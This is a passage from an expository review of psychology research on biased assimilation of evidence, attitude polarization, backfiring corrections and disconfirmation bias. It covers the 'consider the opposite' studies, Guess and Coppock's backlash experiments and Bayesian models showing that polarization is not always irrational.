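Lord and Lepper later worked with Elizabeth Preston on a way to reduce the bias. They proposed that people judge evidence unfairly because they fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. If so, getting people to think of those possibilities should help more than telling them to be fair.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested two instructions for reducing biased assimilation when people judge new evidence about a social issue. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They asked others to consider how they would have rated each study if exactly the same method had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced biased assimilation more.

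A second experiment dealt with impressions of personality. In such tasks, people trying to find out whether a stranger is an extravert often choose questions that would make almost anybody sound like one, such as how the stranger would liven up a dull party. Telling participants to consider the opposite again worked better than telling them to be fair. In both experiments, which had 150 participants in total, Lord, Preston and Lepper also tried materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious without telling anyone to think about it. These too worked better than the instruction to be fair.

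The personality experiment helps explain the bias because people usually have no reason to want a stranger to be an extravert. If the same exercise reduces bias both there and in judgments about social issues, at least part of the bias probably comes from considering too few possibilities rather than from a wish to be right.

This would explain why asking students to be fair had a weaker effect. A student who criticizes only the unwelcome study may already think she is being fair, so telling her to be fair gives her nothing new to do. Asking what she would have said if the result had been the opposite gives her a specific check to make, the same comparison the researchers made by swapping the results.

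Motives could still matter. If they work by narrowing the search, as Kunda argues, an exercise that widens it should also weaken their influence. The experiments therefore suggest where the bias can be interrupted, but they do not show what causes it.

The instruction to be fair made the researchers' aim more obvious than the question did, but it was less effective at evening out people's ratings. This suggests that the question didn't work just by revealing what the researchers were looking for.

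Further support comes from research on anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked experts in a real-world setting to list arguments against a value they had been given, which reduced its influence on their estimates. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive, which suggests that considering the opposite counteracts the anchor's effect without eliminating it.

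These studies apply the strategy to a different bias, anchoring, and don't repeat the 1984 experiment on social issues. An expert who lists reasons why a number is too high probably has little attachment to that number. Someone with a firm view on capital punishment is more attached to it, so the anchoring results are only indirect evidence that the exercise would work for her.

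## Whether mixed evidence drives opposing sides further apart

Lord, Ross and Lepper also concluded from their death-penalty experiment that mixed evidence makes opinions on both sides more extreme. If it generally does, publishing more research on a disputed question will deepen the dispute. Later researchers have readily reproduced the skewed ratings of evidence, but most have not found that opinions move further apart.

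### What counts as polarization

Attitude polarization requires the gap between opponents to grow after they see the same evidence, not just that they still disagree or that the gap fails to shrink. Suppose a supporter of a claim thinks it is 67% likely to be true and an opponent thinks it is 11% likely. They read a study and agree on a likelihood ratio of 4, then later read a second, independent study of the same strength.

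| | Supporter | Opponent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 67% | 11% | 56 points |
| After one study | 89% | 33% | 56 points |
| After two studies | 97% | 67% | 30 points |

The first study moves both readers 22 points toward the claim, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Someone who saw only the gap might call them stubborn, even though both took the study into account. If the second study had been equally strong evidence against the claim, its likelihood ratio of 1/4 would have canceled the first and returned both readers to where they started. People who agree about the strength of evenly balanced evidence should therefore end up with the beliefs they started with.

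The gap between people's beliefs can widen even when everyone follows the evidence. The distance between Daphne and Rita grew from 32 to 57 points, although they gave their study the same weight. Lord and his coauthors made the more specific claim that mixed evidence pushes supporters and opponents in opposite directions.

Group polarization is a different phenomenon, despite its similar name. Myers and Twenge, in *Group Polarization*, describe how people who already lean the same way tend to strengthen their shared attitude when they talk to each other. This can happen without an opponent present or any evidence to read. Discussion among people with differing views seems to work differently. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material and discusses it in small groups. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue from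 21 of these polls and found that polarization was neither routine nor strong. If anything, attitudes shifted slightly toward moderation.

### Asking people how much they have changed

The 1979 study relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed instead of comparing their views before and after reading. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) used both methods. On capital punishment, people's own reports showed polarization, which was generally stronger among those with extreme views, but comparing their attitudes before and after showed none. On affirmative action, even the self-reports showed no polarization.

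Miller and his coauthors also expected people who reported becoming more extreme to write particularly strong essays afterward, but their essays were not particularly strong. People who reported becoming less extreme did write relatively weak essays, so the reports are not meaningless.

Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, explain the discrepancy partly by response substitution, in which people answer a different question from the one they were asked. In 2017 a polling firm asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate. About 29% said "more likely." The allegations are unlikely to have increased support among all these voters, many of whom probably meant that they supported him anyway.

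To test this, Graham and Coppock used a real but little-known politician, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Some participants read a profile of him that included the accusation and said whether it made them more or less likely to support him. Among Democrats, 87% said less likely, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Other participants read the profile either with or without the accusation and rated how likely they were to support him on a 7-point scale. The difference between these two groups' average ratings is the accusation's actual effect. Contrary to the self-reports, the accusation lowered support by 2.01 points among Republicans and had almost no effect among Democrats (0.02 points).

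Across nine such tests, letting people first state how much they supported the politician or policy reduced the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points. Graham and Coppock recommend instead asking people for their present opinion and then for the opinion they would have had without the information. This works better but not perfectly. For the Minnesota legislator, it gave a fall of 0.49 points among Democrats and 1.07 among Republicans. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)*, a later list of corrections, does not change their evidence that the usual question gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often than the recommended pair does.

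After reading the study's details, the students in 1979 reported similar shifts toward their own side whichever result it had found. Response substitution would explain this, because students using the scale to show which side they were on would answer similarly in either case.

Measuring attitudes before and after reading can also miss polarization, because someone who marks 7 on a 7-point scale beforehand cannot mark 8 afterward. Miller and his coauthors found the most reported polarization among people with extreme views, who have the least room to show it on a fixed scale. Their null result is therefore weaker evidence against polarization than it appears.

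Whether a shift counts as polarization can also depend on where it starts. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished between people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one and people who moved from neutral to moderate. They regard only the first group as polarizing, since the second may still be working out what they think. By this standard, they found polarization to be "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence.

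Kuhn and Lao also argue that the evidence may not cause the shifts that do occur, because engaging with the topic is enough. This fits older research by Tesser and Cowan (1975), who note in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change* that people who think about something end up with more polarized attitudes toward it than people whom an experimenter distracts. They suggest that thinking brings up further ideas that agree with the initial attitude. If so, a student who spent an hour thinking about capital punishment with nothing to read might also become more extreme, and an experiment in which everyone reads the same two studies could not reveal this.

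### Experiments that vary the evidence

Guess and Coppock consider the lack of a comparison group the main flaw in the 1979 design. In the three experiments of *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, they randomly assigned people to different evidence and looked for backlash, which occurs when evidence for a position leaves a person less favorable to it than she would have been without that evidence. Because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the evidence, they compared group averages, separately for people who had supported the policy in an earlier survey and people who had opposed it.

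The first experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, soon after a mass shooting in Orlando. Some participants saw graphs from an invented study in which states with stricter gun laws had either fewer or more gun deaths and assaults. Others saw nothing.

The second had 1,169 participants from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Most watched two videos that both argued for raising the minimum wage, both argued against it, or took opposite sides. A smaller group watched neutral videos.

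The third, also on Mechanical Turk, had 686 participants and used updated versions of the 1979 studies. Each person read two reports on whether the death penalty deters crime. Each report supported deterrence, contradicted it or was inconclusive, and the combination varied from person to person.

This table gives the average effects, adjusted for participants' characteristics and, in the last two experiments, their earlier views. An asterisk marks effects statistically significant at the 5% level.

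| Outcome | Evidence | Effect on opponents | Effect on supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share favoring stricter gun laws | For stricter laws | +2 points | +1 point |
| | Against stricter laws | −3 points | −7 points* |
| Preferred minimum wage | Two videos for a raise | +$0.60 | +$1.40* |
| | Two videos against a raise | −$0.70* | −$1.70* |
| Belief that the death penalty deters, 1 to 7 | Each report for deterrence | +0.31* | +0.12 |
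| | Each report against deterrence | −0.20* | −0.36* |

Every effect in the table is in the direction of the evidence. With a second outcome from each experiment included, 23 of 24 estimates are in that direction, and the exception is tiny. Effects on a broader index of gun policy opinions were close to zero for everyone, which Guess and Coppock think may reflect the heated debate at the time. In the other two experiments, the effects had shrunk somewhat but were still present at least ten days later.

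The death-penalty experiment also allows a direct test of the 1979 claim, because some people read one report on each side and others read two inconclusive reports. If mixed evidence polarizes, it should raise belief in deterrence among supporters and lower it among opponents. Guess and Coppock's estimates imply that, compared with the inconclusive reports, mixed evidence raised belief in both groups, by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents, although only the second difference was statistically significant. Perhaps this happened because readers took an inconclusive report as a sign that the death penalty has no effect.

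The limits of the scale could explain some of the other results. Among people who read mixed evidence, support for the death penalty averaged 5.86 out of 7 for supporters and 1.76 for opponents, so neither group had much room to become more extreme. Both had more room on the question about deterrence, where the averages were 5.08 and 2.47, but there was no sign of backlash there either.

The results of the minimum-wage experiment are less clear. Guess and Coppock checked whether opinions were more spread out after the videos. The standard deviation of people's preferred minimum wage was $4.28 after one mixed pair, with a former Labor Secretary arguing for a raise and an economics professor against, compared with $2.77 after the neutral videos. This may be the closest their experiments came to showing that mixed evidence divides people. But opinions also spread out if everyone moves in the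 direction the evidence supports and some move much further than others. In the table, supporters moved on average more than twice as far as opponents, so two videos in favor of a raise widened the gap between the sides and two against narrowed it.

An average effect can hide individuals whose views moved against the evidence. The design can therefore show that backlash happened in a group, but it can't show that nobody experienced it. Guess and Coppock suggest that this has helped make backlash seem common, since only its presence gives a clear finding. They looked for backlash by party, ideology and strength of opinion. Their appendix reports one hint of it, among people who considered gun control unimportant. Theories of motivated reasoning predict the opposite pattern, and the result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of groups tested.

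Guess and Coppock also used a statistical model to predict each participant's response from their characteristics, and reported that 93% of people would respond positively to positive evidence. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020), British Journal of Political Science 50(4)* reports that rerunning the model gave a share between 97.7% and 99.6%. These figures are predictions about types of people, so they don't rule out individual exceptions.

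### Parallel updating

Coppock has since argued more broadly, in *Persuasion in Parallel*, that people who disagree respond to the same information by changing their views in the same direction and by about the same amount. He draws on original experiments, replications and reanalyses of other people's data. If he is right, opposing groups would stay roughly as far apart as they were, even though both had learned something.

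The claim that both sides move in the same direction has better support than the claim that they move by the same amount. In the death-penalty experiment, replacing two reports against deterrence with two in favor raised belief in deterrence by about one point in both groups, but it raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among supporters and only 0.23 among opponents. Whether two changes count as equal also depends on the scale, since Daphne's and Rita's changes were equal in odds but not in percentage points.

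*Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) reports a more recent test, in which 1,514 people in May 2016 read either an article about the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, or an unrelated text. The articles claimed that the law was either slowing or speeding up the growth of health costs, an issue that Democrats and Republicans considered about equally important, and gave either strong or weak evidence. All eight estimated effects of articles that challenged readers' partisan views were statistically significant and in the direction of the evidence. On average, the articles reduced the gap between the parties' attitudes to the law by about 4 percentage points.

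Kim also looked for bias that earlier researchers might have missed. Weak evidence, which should be easier to dismiss, moved people less but didn't make them any more partisan. People changed their opinions of the law as well as their beliefs about the facts. After 80 and 160 days most of the effects had faded, and those of congenial articles had lasted no longer than those of unwelcome ones.

In Guess and Coppock's death-penalty experiment, beliefs moved in parallel even though people rated the evidence very unequally. One possible explanation is that people can still learn from a study they rate poorly, as a doctor can from a sloppy trial. Response substitution, in which people use a survey question to express an opinion it didn't ask for, may also play a role. Graham and Coppock give the example of a diner who enjoyed the service but hated the food, and who rates the service "terrible"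 because nobody asked about the food. A supporter of the death penalty might similarly give a study a low grade to register disagreement with its conclusion. These experiments didn't test whether response substitution explains the ratings, but if it does, the ratings exaggerate how unevenly people use the evidence.

### Corrections that backfire

The backfire effect is a special case of backlash in which a correction strengthens the false belief it contradicts. Guess and Coppock trace the general idea of backlash to a 1944 study of voters by Paul Lazarsfeld and two colleagues, who noticed "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard.

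In a 2010 study, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had people read mock news articles containing a misleading claim, sometimes followed by a correction. One article suggested that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Conservatives who read the correction, which explained that no such weapons had been found, became more convinced that Iraq had possessed them.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then repeated the design on a much larger scale. In the version that Guess and Coppock describe, only one of 36 corrections backfired. Wood and Porter eventually tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people and concluded that no correction had reliably caused backfire. They chose issues on which Americans were already polarized, where backfire should have been easiest to find. Their replication did not reproduce the original result for Iraq.

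A few related findings have held up better or remain untested. Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues found in 2014 that correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already wary of them say they were less willing to vaccinate, and Nyhan and Reifler found something similar for the flu vaccine a year later. A parent can accept that a rumor is false and still come away more nervous about vaccines, so a drop in stated willingness does not show that the correction strengthened the false belief. Guess and Coppock also cite a 2016 study by Jack Zhou in which some messages about climate change had the opposite of their intended effect on Republicans.

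Kim surveys the later research and concludes that it does not support the idea that partisan resistance to evidence is pervasive or inevitable. Corrections often fail to persuade everyone, but someone who publishes one has little reason to expect it to make matters worse.

### When opinions do move apart

Guess and Coppock suspected that evidence might still divide people when the two sides routinely insult each other. Kim's second experiment, with 4,506 participants in August 2018, tested this. Before reading about the health care law, people completed one of two exercises designed to make their feelings about the parties more mixed or more one-sided. Some of the articles also contained derogatory remarks.

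People became less receptive to uncongenial information and more receptive to congenial information when Kim stirred up hostility toward the other party or when the article was rude. Democrats and Republicans then disagreed more after considering the same material. Kim also simulated how unbiased Bayesians would have updated. Participants' actual changes in opinion matched the simulation almost perfectly in the neutral setting but not in the hostile one.

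These results may explain some of the experiments that did find polarization. In 2006, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported that people's attitudes grew stronger after they read arguments on both sides, but the researchers had deliberately chosen arguments likely to provoke strong feelings. In 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues found that partisans became more set in their views after following accounts from the other side on Twitter, where they may have encountered plenty of abuse along with the opposing arguments.

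The exercise about the parties is better evidence of motivated reasoning than the rude articles are. A Republican who reads an article that insults Republicans could reasonably judge its writer careless or unfair and give its facts less weight. The exercise came before the article and contained no information about the article's writer or how health costs had changed. Since Kim assigned it at random, differences in what people already knew or valued can't easily explain its effect on how they responded to the evidence. But the experiment covered one law, took place in a single session and used paid online participants, so it is unclear how long the extra disagreement lasts or how much hostility it takes to produce it.

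## Closer scrutiny of unwelcome arguments

People may rate unwelcome evidence poorly because they dismiss it with little thought, or because they examine it more closely than evidence they like and so find more wrong with it. Kim summarizes the usual account of partisan reasoning as dismissing unwelcome information and accepting the rest uncritically. Disconfirmation bias takes more effort, because people try to refute the unwelcome argument. They should therefore spend more time on it than on an argument they like, whereas they should spend less if they simply dismiss it.

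### How the search for rebuttals works

Edwards and Smith describe the process in four steps:

1. Reading an argument automatically brings related material to mind, including the reader's own beliefs about the issue.
2. If the argument clashes with those beliefs, she deliberately searches her memory for material to use against it. If it fits them, she skips the search.
3. The search turns up objections to the argument's premise or its conclusion.
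4. She combines these with anything else she has noticed and judges how strong the argument is.

A supporter of the death penalty who reads that it may kill innocent people might remember that courts hear appeals and that prisons also hold innocent people. Both points may be good, but her reasoning is biased because she never looks for equally good points against the arguments on her own side.

Two other explanations predict the same low ratings. Supporters and opponents may have different facts in memory, so each side mostly recalls material that supports its view. Or, as Edwards and Smith read Kunda, people may start every search from the conclusion they prefer. Under either explanation, people should recall about as much after a welcome argument as after an unwelcome one. Only the four-step model predicts more thoughts about the unwelcome one. The model does not explain why people start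 the search, and Edwards and Smith leave open whether a wish to undermine the argument prompts it.

### Fourteen short arguments

In their first experiment, they surveyed University of Michigan students about their opinions, and 54 of the students came to the laboratory four to six weeks later. There they read arguments for and against seven proposals, including abolishing the death penalty, requiring parental consent for minors' abortions and letting gay couples adopt. Each argument had one premise and one conclusion. For example, the argument for keeping the death penalty was that an executed person will never commit another crime.

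The students rated each argument from 1 to 7, with instructions to judge how well the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether they agreed with it. A computer recorded how long they read. Afterward they had three minutes per issue to list whatever came to mind about one of the two conclusions.

On five of the seven issues, students with firm views rated the unwelcome argument about half as strong as the welcome one. They also spent significantly longer reading it on those five issues, which counts against the idea that they simply dismissed it, although the average reading time was only about 12 seconds and the difference was a matter of seconds. Students listed significantly more thoughts about an unwelcome conclusion on only three issues, but on all five they listed more rebuttals than students who agreed with it did.

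The two exceptions were the execution of murderers under 16 and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. Edwards and Smith suggest that students knew and cared less about these issues, but their own survey gives this explanation little support. Students reported knowing little more about gay adoption (2.50 on a 4-point scale) than about the two exceptions (2.48 each), and they felt exactly as strongly about the death penalty as about blood alcohol checks. Yet they showed the bias on both gay adoption and the death penalty.

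The second experiment, with 85 students at Brown University, dealt with emotion. Edwards and Smith chose supporters and opponents of the death penalty who had scored near the average on a test of facts about it, so that differences in knowledge could not explain much. All read the same argument against the death penalty and listed their thoughts. Supporters listed 5.2 thoughts on average, about 4.0 of them rebuttals, while opponents listed 3.5, about 1.1 of them rebuttals.

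Supporters with strong feelings about the issue rated the argument lower and produced more rebuttals than supporters with equally extreme views but weaker feelings. They also repeated themselves more, although the instructions asked for distinct thoughts. In the first experiment, for example, a student who objected to a ban on gay adoption wrote that gay couples could provide as much care as other couples, and then that they could provide as much supervision and money. If people judge an argument by how many objections they can list, repeating objections makes the argument look weaker than it is. But Edwards and Smith measured emotion instead of inducing it, and they did not time the reading in this experiment, so they cannot show that strong feelings cause longer scrutiny.

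The students listed their thoughts after rating the arguments. The rebuttals may have caused the low ratings, as in the model, or the students may have thought of some of them afterward to justify the ratings. All seven issues also concern what people ought to do, so they are not contested claims in the strict sense. How well "innocent people may die" supports abolition depends partly on how much weight a reader gives that risk compared with others, so two careful readers could disagree.

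### Choosing what to read

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, added a measure that Edwards and Smith had not used. They ran two studies on affirmative action and gun control, with 126 and 136 participants. Participants rated the strength of arguments for and against a policy from 0 to 100 and listed their thoughts about some of the arguments. In another task, they chose which arguments to read, knowing only which group each one came from.

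Participants rated arguments on their own side as stronger. When they listed their thoughts, they argued against the opposing arguments but did not challenge the supporting ones. The evidence that they spent longer on unwelcome arguments was weaker. The average difference was only one or two seconds and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.068), although in some comparisons it reached 4 to 7 seconds, or 25% to 50%.

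When participants could choose their sources, they favored those that shared their views. This is hard to explain as careful checking, because testing the other side's case requires reading it. However, the sources in this task were partisan, and a person might reasonably expect to learn more from a group she trusts.

Taber and Lodge also reported attitude polarization, mainly among participants with the strongest initial attitudes and those who knew most about politics. They compared how extreme people's attitudes were before and after the tasks. A slope above 1 in the line relating the two means that attitudes became more extreme. With a slope of 1.2, for example, someone who began 10 points from neutral would end up 12 points away. This result is much less secure than the findings on ratings and rebuttals, because the studies had no comparison group that read nothing, and experiments that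 randomized evidence mostly found no polarization.

Later work has mostly supported the basic pattern. An experiment on eight local and national issues found that people again failed to set their prior beliefs aside when they judged arguments, and it also found polarization. Political knowledge and the strength of people's attitudes made a difference, but the format of the argument did not. Kraft, Lodge and Taber (2015), in *Why People "Don't Trust the Evidence"*, reviewed studies on public beliefs about science and found that committed ideologues were excessively skeptical of scientific evidence, whatever the subject. Taber and Lodge co-wrote that review, so it is not an independent check on their account.

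### Better reasoning about a threatening rule

The questions in these experiments had no correct answer, so the results cannot show whether the extra scrutiny made people's judgments worse. In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) used Peter Wason's logic puzzle, which does have a correct answer. The solver sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides might be E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The solver must turn over only the cards needed to test the rule.

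The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is useless because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. Usually only about 20% of people solve the puzzle, and the most common mistakes are choosing the 4 and leaving out the 7.

Dawson and her colleagues gave 44 students a questionnaire that classified them as high or low in "emotional lability," the strength and volatility of their emotions. Some students then tested the rule that everyone high in lability in a group of monks and rabbis had died early, and the others tested the same rule about everyone low in it. Of the students whose own type the rule linked to early death, 46% chose the right cards, compared with 10% of the rest. Nearly all the students picked the obvious card, but those whose own type was linked to early death were more likely to see that they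 also had to check the person who had died late.

In a second study, 80 students tested stereotypes that they had suggested themselves, such as "all women are bad drivers."

| Stereotype in the rule | Number of students | Solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, about the student's own group | 31 | 52% |
| Negative, about another group | 25 | 16% |
| Positive, about the student's own group | 14 | 14% |
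| Positive, about another group | 10 | 20% |

Students' familiarity with their own group does not explain the difference, since they did no better with flattering stereotypes about it. The students who tested welcome rules also did about as badly as people usually do on this puzzle. In these small samples, wanting a rule to be false greatly improved reasoning, and there was no visible harm from wanting it to be true.

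Dawson and colleagues explain this by saying that people implicitly ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like, and can nearly always find some support for it. When they dislike a claim, they ask "Must I believe this?" and look for an exception. The researchers also report that in their other studies, people who wanted to reject a claim still accepted it when the evidence was solid. They don't suggest that the students had become better at logic or would do better on the next puzzle.

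The stereotype study can't fully separate wishes from beliefs. A woman who tests the rule about drivers may dislike it, but she probably also thinks it is false. The lability study separates them better, because the students had no earlier opinion about a link between monks' emotions and how long they lived.

A later experiment shows that both people's wishes and their knowledge of the outcome can affect how they test a claim. Thibodeau, Peebles and colleagues (2015), in *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along*, used a version of the card puzzle with claims like those pundits make, such as that the incumbent always wins in a year when unemployment drops. Just before the 2012 American presidential election, liberals were especially good at looking for exceptions to claims that implied a victory for the Republican, Mitt Romney, though the evidence of motivated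 reasoning was only partial. Just after the election, people tried to refute claims that conflicted with the result, regardless of their politics.

### When extra checking is good practice

Edwards and Smith themselves offer a defense of the people in their experiments, which they credit to Patrick Maher. Checking an argument takes effort, so it is worthwhile only when

chance of finding a flaw × value of finding it > cost of looking

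If catching a flaw is worth ten times the effort of checking, a reader should check whenever the chance of finding one is above 10%. An argument is more likely to contain a flaw if she has good reason to think its conclusion is false, so she should check such arguments first. People rightly do this all the time. For example, a shopkeeper whose till is $500 short counts again, but she may not bother if it balances.

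The defense justifies the decision to check, but not what people do with the result. Suppose a woman reads ten studies that support her view and ten that oppose it. Four on each side are too flawed to count as evidence, and each sound study should get a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of its conclusion. The evidence is evenly balanced, so it shouldn't change her beliefs.

| What she checks | How she counts the studies | Effect on the odds of her view |
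|---|---|---|
| All twenty | Six sound ones on each side, at 2 | None |
| Only the unwelcome ten | Ten welcome ones at 2, six unwelcome ones at 2 | Multiplied by 16 |
| Only the unwelcome ten | Ten welcome ones at 1.5, six unwelcome ones at 2 | Multiplied by 0.9 |

In the second row, she has found only real flaws but has still become sixteen times too confident. In the third, she takes into account that some of the welcome studies, which she never checked, are probably flawed too. If a sound study gets the right answer two times in three and a flawed one does no better than a coin toss, an unchecked study should count with a ratio of 1.5. Using that ratio for the welcome studies brings her almost back to even. Uneven checking therefore does harm when people treat unchecked evidence as though it had passed.

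Edwards and Smith limit the defense in two other ways. A prior belief justifies extra checking only if the person reached it by reasonable means, and they doubt that everyone's views on abortion qualify. Repeating an objection also doesn't count as raising a second one. Taber and Lodge also accept that some skepticism is healthy and that attitudes shouldn't change with every new argument. They find it harder to excuse people who avoid opposing information, or whose views move further apart after reading the same arguments.

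Researchers could separate sensible checking from bias by varying how surprising a result is independently of how welcome it is. For example, a committed environmentalist may expect bad news about the climate and hate it, while good news would surprise and please her. If she examines the good news harder, she is checking what she has reason to doubt, but if she examines the bad news harder, her wishes are probably guiding her. The puzzle about the election comes close to this design, because the result changed what people believed without changing whom they had wanted to win.

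Researchers could also plant flaws in some arguments and leave others sound. People who check carefully would lower their ratings of unwelcome arguments mainly when those arguments were flawed, while people looking for any excuse would mark down the sound ones too. Neither Edwards and Smith nor Taber and Lodge did this, so their experiments show that people work harder against arguments they dislike, but not how often their objections are good.

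## Telling bias from reasonable reliance on prior beliefs

A doctor who reads a study claiming that an herbal tea cures cancer should suspect the study even before she finds a flaw in it. She has good grounds for thinking the tea doesn't work, so a mistake or fraud is a more likely explanation for the result. If people have equally good grounds for their views on gun control, they should also trust a study less when it contradicts those views. In that case, rating opposing studies lower than supportive ones doesn't by itself prove that people are believing what they want to believe or reasoning badly.

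Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, quote Lord, Ross and Lepper as having "no real quarrel" with those of their own students who inferred that studies supporting their expectations were better. Lord, Ross and Lepper thought the students' mistake was using these skewed ratings afterward to strengthen the belief that had skewed them.

### What a judge who is 80% sure should think

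Suppose a credible study reaches the right conclusion 75% of the time and a worthless one 50% of the time. A judge can't tell from a summary which kind of study it describes, but she knows that 60% of studies are credible.

If she reads 1,000 studies, each about a different claim of which she is 80% sure, she should expect 65% of the 600 credible studies to agree with her, because credible studies support 75% of the true claims and 25% of the false ones (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25%). The 400 worthless ones should split evenly.

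| | Supports her view | Opposes her view |
|---|---|---|
| Credible studies | 390 | 210 |
| Worthless studies | 200 | 200 |
| Share that are credible | 66% | 51% |

If she sees just one of these studies, she should think it about 66% likely to be credible if it supports her view and 51% likely if it opposes it, regardless of what she wants to be true.

She should still give both results equal weight. A study from this pool supports a true claim 65% of the time and a false one 35%, so the likelihood ratio is 1.86 for a supporting study and 1/1.86 for an opposing one. By Bayes' rule, a supporting study alone takes her from 80% to 88%, an opposing study alone takes her from 80% to 68%, and the two together leave her at 80%.

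She makes a mistake if she treats the two ratings as new facts about the studies and uses them to count the same evidence again. A supporting study that is 66% likely to be credible has a likelihood ratio of 1.99, while an opposing one that is 51% likely to be credible has a weaker ratio of 1/1.69. Counting the pair this way raises her confidence from 80% to 82.5% and lowers that of an opponent who began at 20% to 17.5%. If she then rates the studies again using her new confidence and counts them once more, she reaches 85%, although she has read nothing new.

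The argument justifies only a limited discount. Even if the judge were certain of the claim, she should give an opposing study a 43% chance of being credible, because credible studies are wrong a quarter of the time. The discount also shrinks as she learns more about the study itself. If the description of its method has made her 95% sure that it is credible, her ratings should be 96% for a supporting result and 93% for an opposing one. Unequal ratings are therefore much easier to justify when readers see a vague summary than when they see a detailed one. It is hard to say how much of the gap in the death-penalty experiments this justifies, because a rating on a scale from −8 to 8 doesn't translate into a probability.

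### How the same evidence can push reasonable people apart

The judge and her opponent should both keep the beliefs they started with, because they agree about how studies work. But people with different background beliefs can reasonably change their views in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Jern and colleagues give the example of two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is better.

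Jern and colleagues generalize the chess example with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of what depends on what, with probabilities attached. They assume that two people agree on the diagram and on how the evidence arises, and disagree only about how probable the starting facts are. If nothing besides the disputed claim influences the evidence, the two must move in the same direction, so it is as irrational for them to move toward each other as to move apart. If something else also influences the evidence, as the choice of colors does in the chess game, they can rationally move in opposite directions. When Jern and colleagues filled in such networks with random probabilities, the two people moved further apart in 5% to 12% of trials, depending on the network.

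Two of Jern and colleagues' models apply to the 1979 experiment. In one, each reader thinks that most researchers disagree with her, and that a study is equally likely to support either side when the researchers' consensus is wrong. A mixed pair of results is more probable if the consensus is wrong (25%) than if it is right (9%), so each reader takes the conflict as a sign that the researchers are wrong and she is right. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, mixed evidence raises a supporter's confidence in the claim from 80% to 88% and lowers an opponent's from 20% to 12%.

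This model fits the actual students badly, because the experimenters had picked people who thought the research supported their views. The other model avoids this problem. In it, readers have a view about how strong the deterrent effect is, from very weak to very strong. A reader who expects a very strong effect dismisses the study that found a very weak one as a fluke and counts the study that found a very strong one, so her confidence rises from 80% to 85%. Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 data can't rule out either model, not that either is correct.

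They also ran their own experiment, using invented diseases so that nobody could have feelings about them. They showed 417 online participants how common four diseases were among patients with the same symptoms. The diseases fell into two classes of two, and participants judged which class a new patient's disease was in. Then they saw two conflicting test results. For some participants, one test pointed to the most common disease in the likelier class and the other to a rare disease in the other class. The second test was probably wrong, so these participants should have become more certain of the likelier class. Others saw a combination that should have made them less certain. A control group saw results that named only the two classes, which should not have changed how certain they were.

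Among participants who also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain when they should have, compared with 22% of the control group. When participants weren't asked that question, the difference from the control group was still significant, but the most common response was to become less certain. So people can polarize for good reasons when they have no stake in the answer, though many fail to.

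Fitting such a model to real disputes is riskier. *Rational Irrationality* fits Bayesian networks to experimental data on climate change to identify what contributes to polarization. A good fit shows which assumptions would make people's responses reasonable. Researchers still have to find out whether people held those assumptions before they saw the evidence, and whether they had any grounds for them.

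Bayesian reasoning does rule out expecting to become more confident in a belief whatever one reads, because a person who expected that should already be more confident. In the model with the mistaken consensus, two opposing studies would lower the supporter's confidence from 80% to 54%. Jern and colleagues contrast this with a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the next spin is red, black or green. The 1979 experiment couldn't distinguish these cases because every participant read one study on each side. Guess and Coppock varied the evidence, and their participants' beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence they saw, which suggests that few of them reasoned like the gambler.

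### Wanting and expecting the same thing

Most experiments compare political groups, and the groups differ in more than what they want to be true. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* argues that few people define themselves by ideology, but political outlook is still a "decent proxy" for the groups they have ties to. Political outlook is probably at least as good a proxy for which newspapers they read, which experts they trust and what they already believe.

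Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this undermines the two standard designs, in which the experimenter switches either a study's result or the party that endorses a policy. Random assignment can identify political motives as the cause only if the switch affects people's judgments through those motives alone, which is usually not the case. When an environmentalist learns that a study found rapid warming, the result matches what she expected as well as suiting her side. A voter who learns that her party backs a policy has also learned something about the policy, as Tappin and McKay's experiments suggested.

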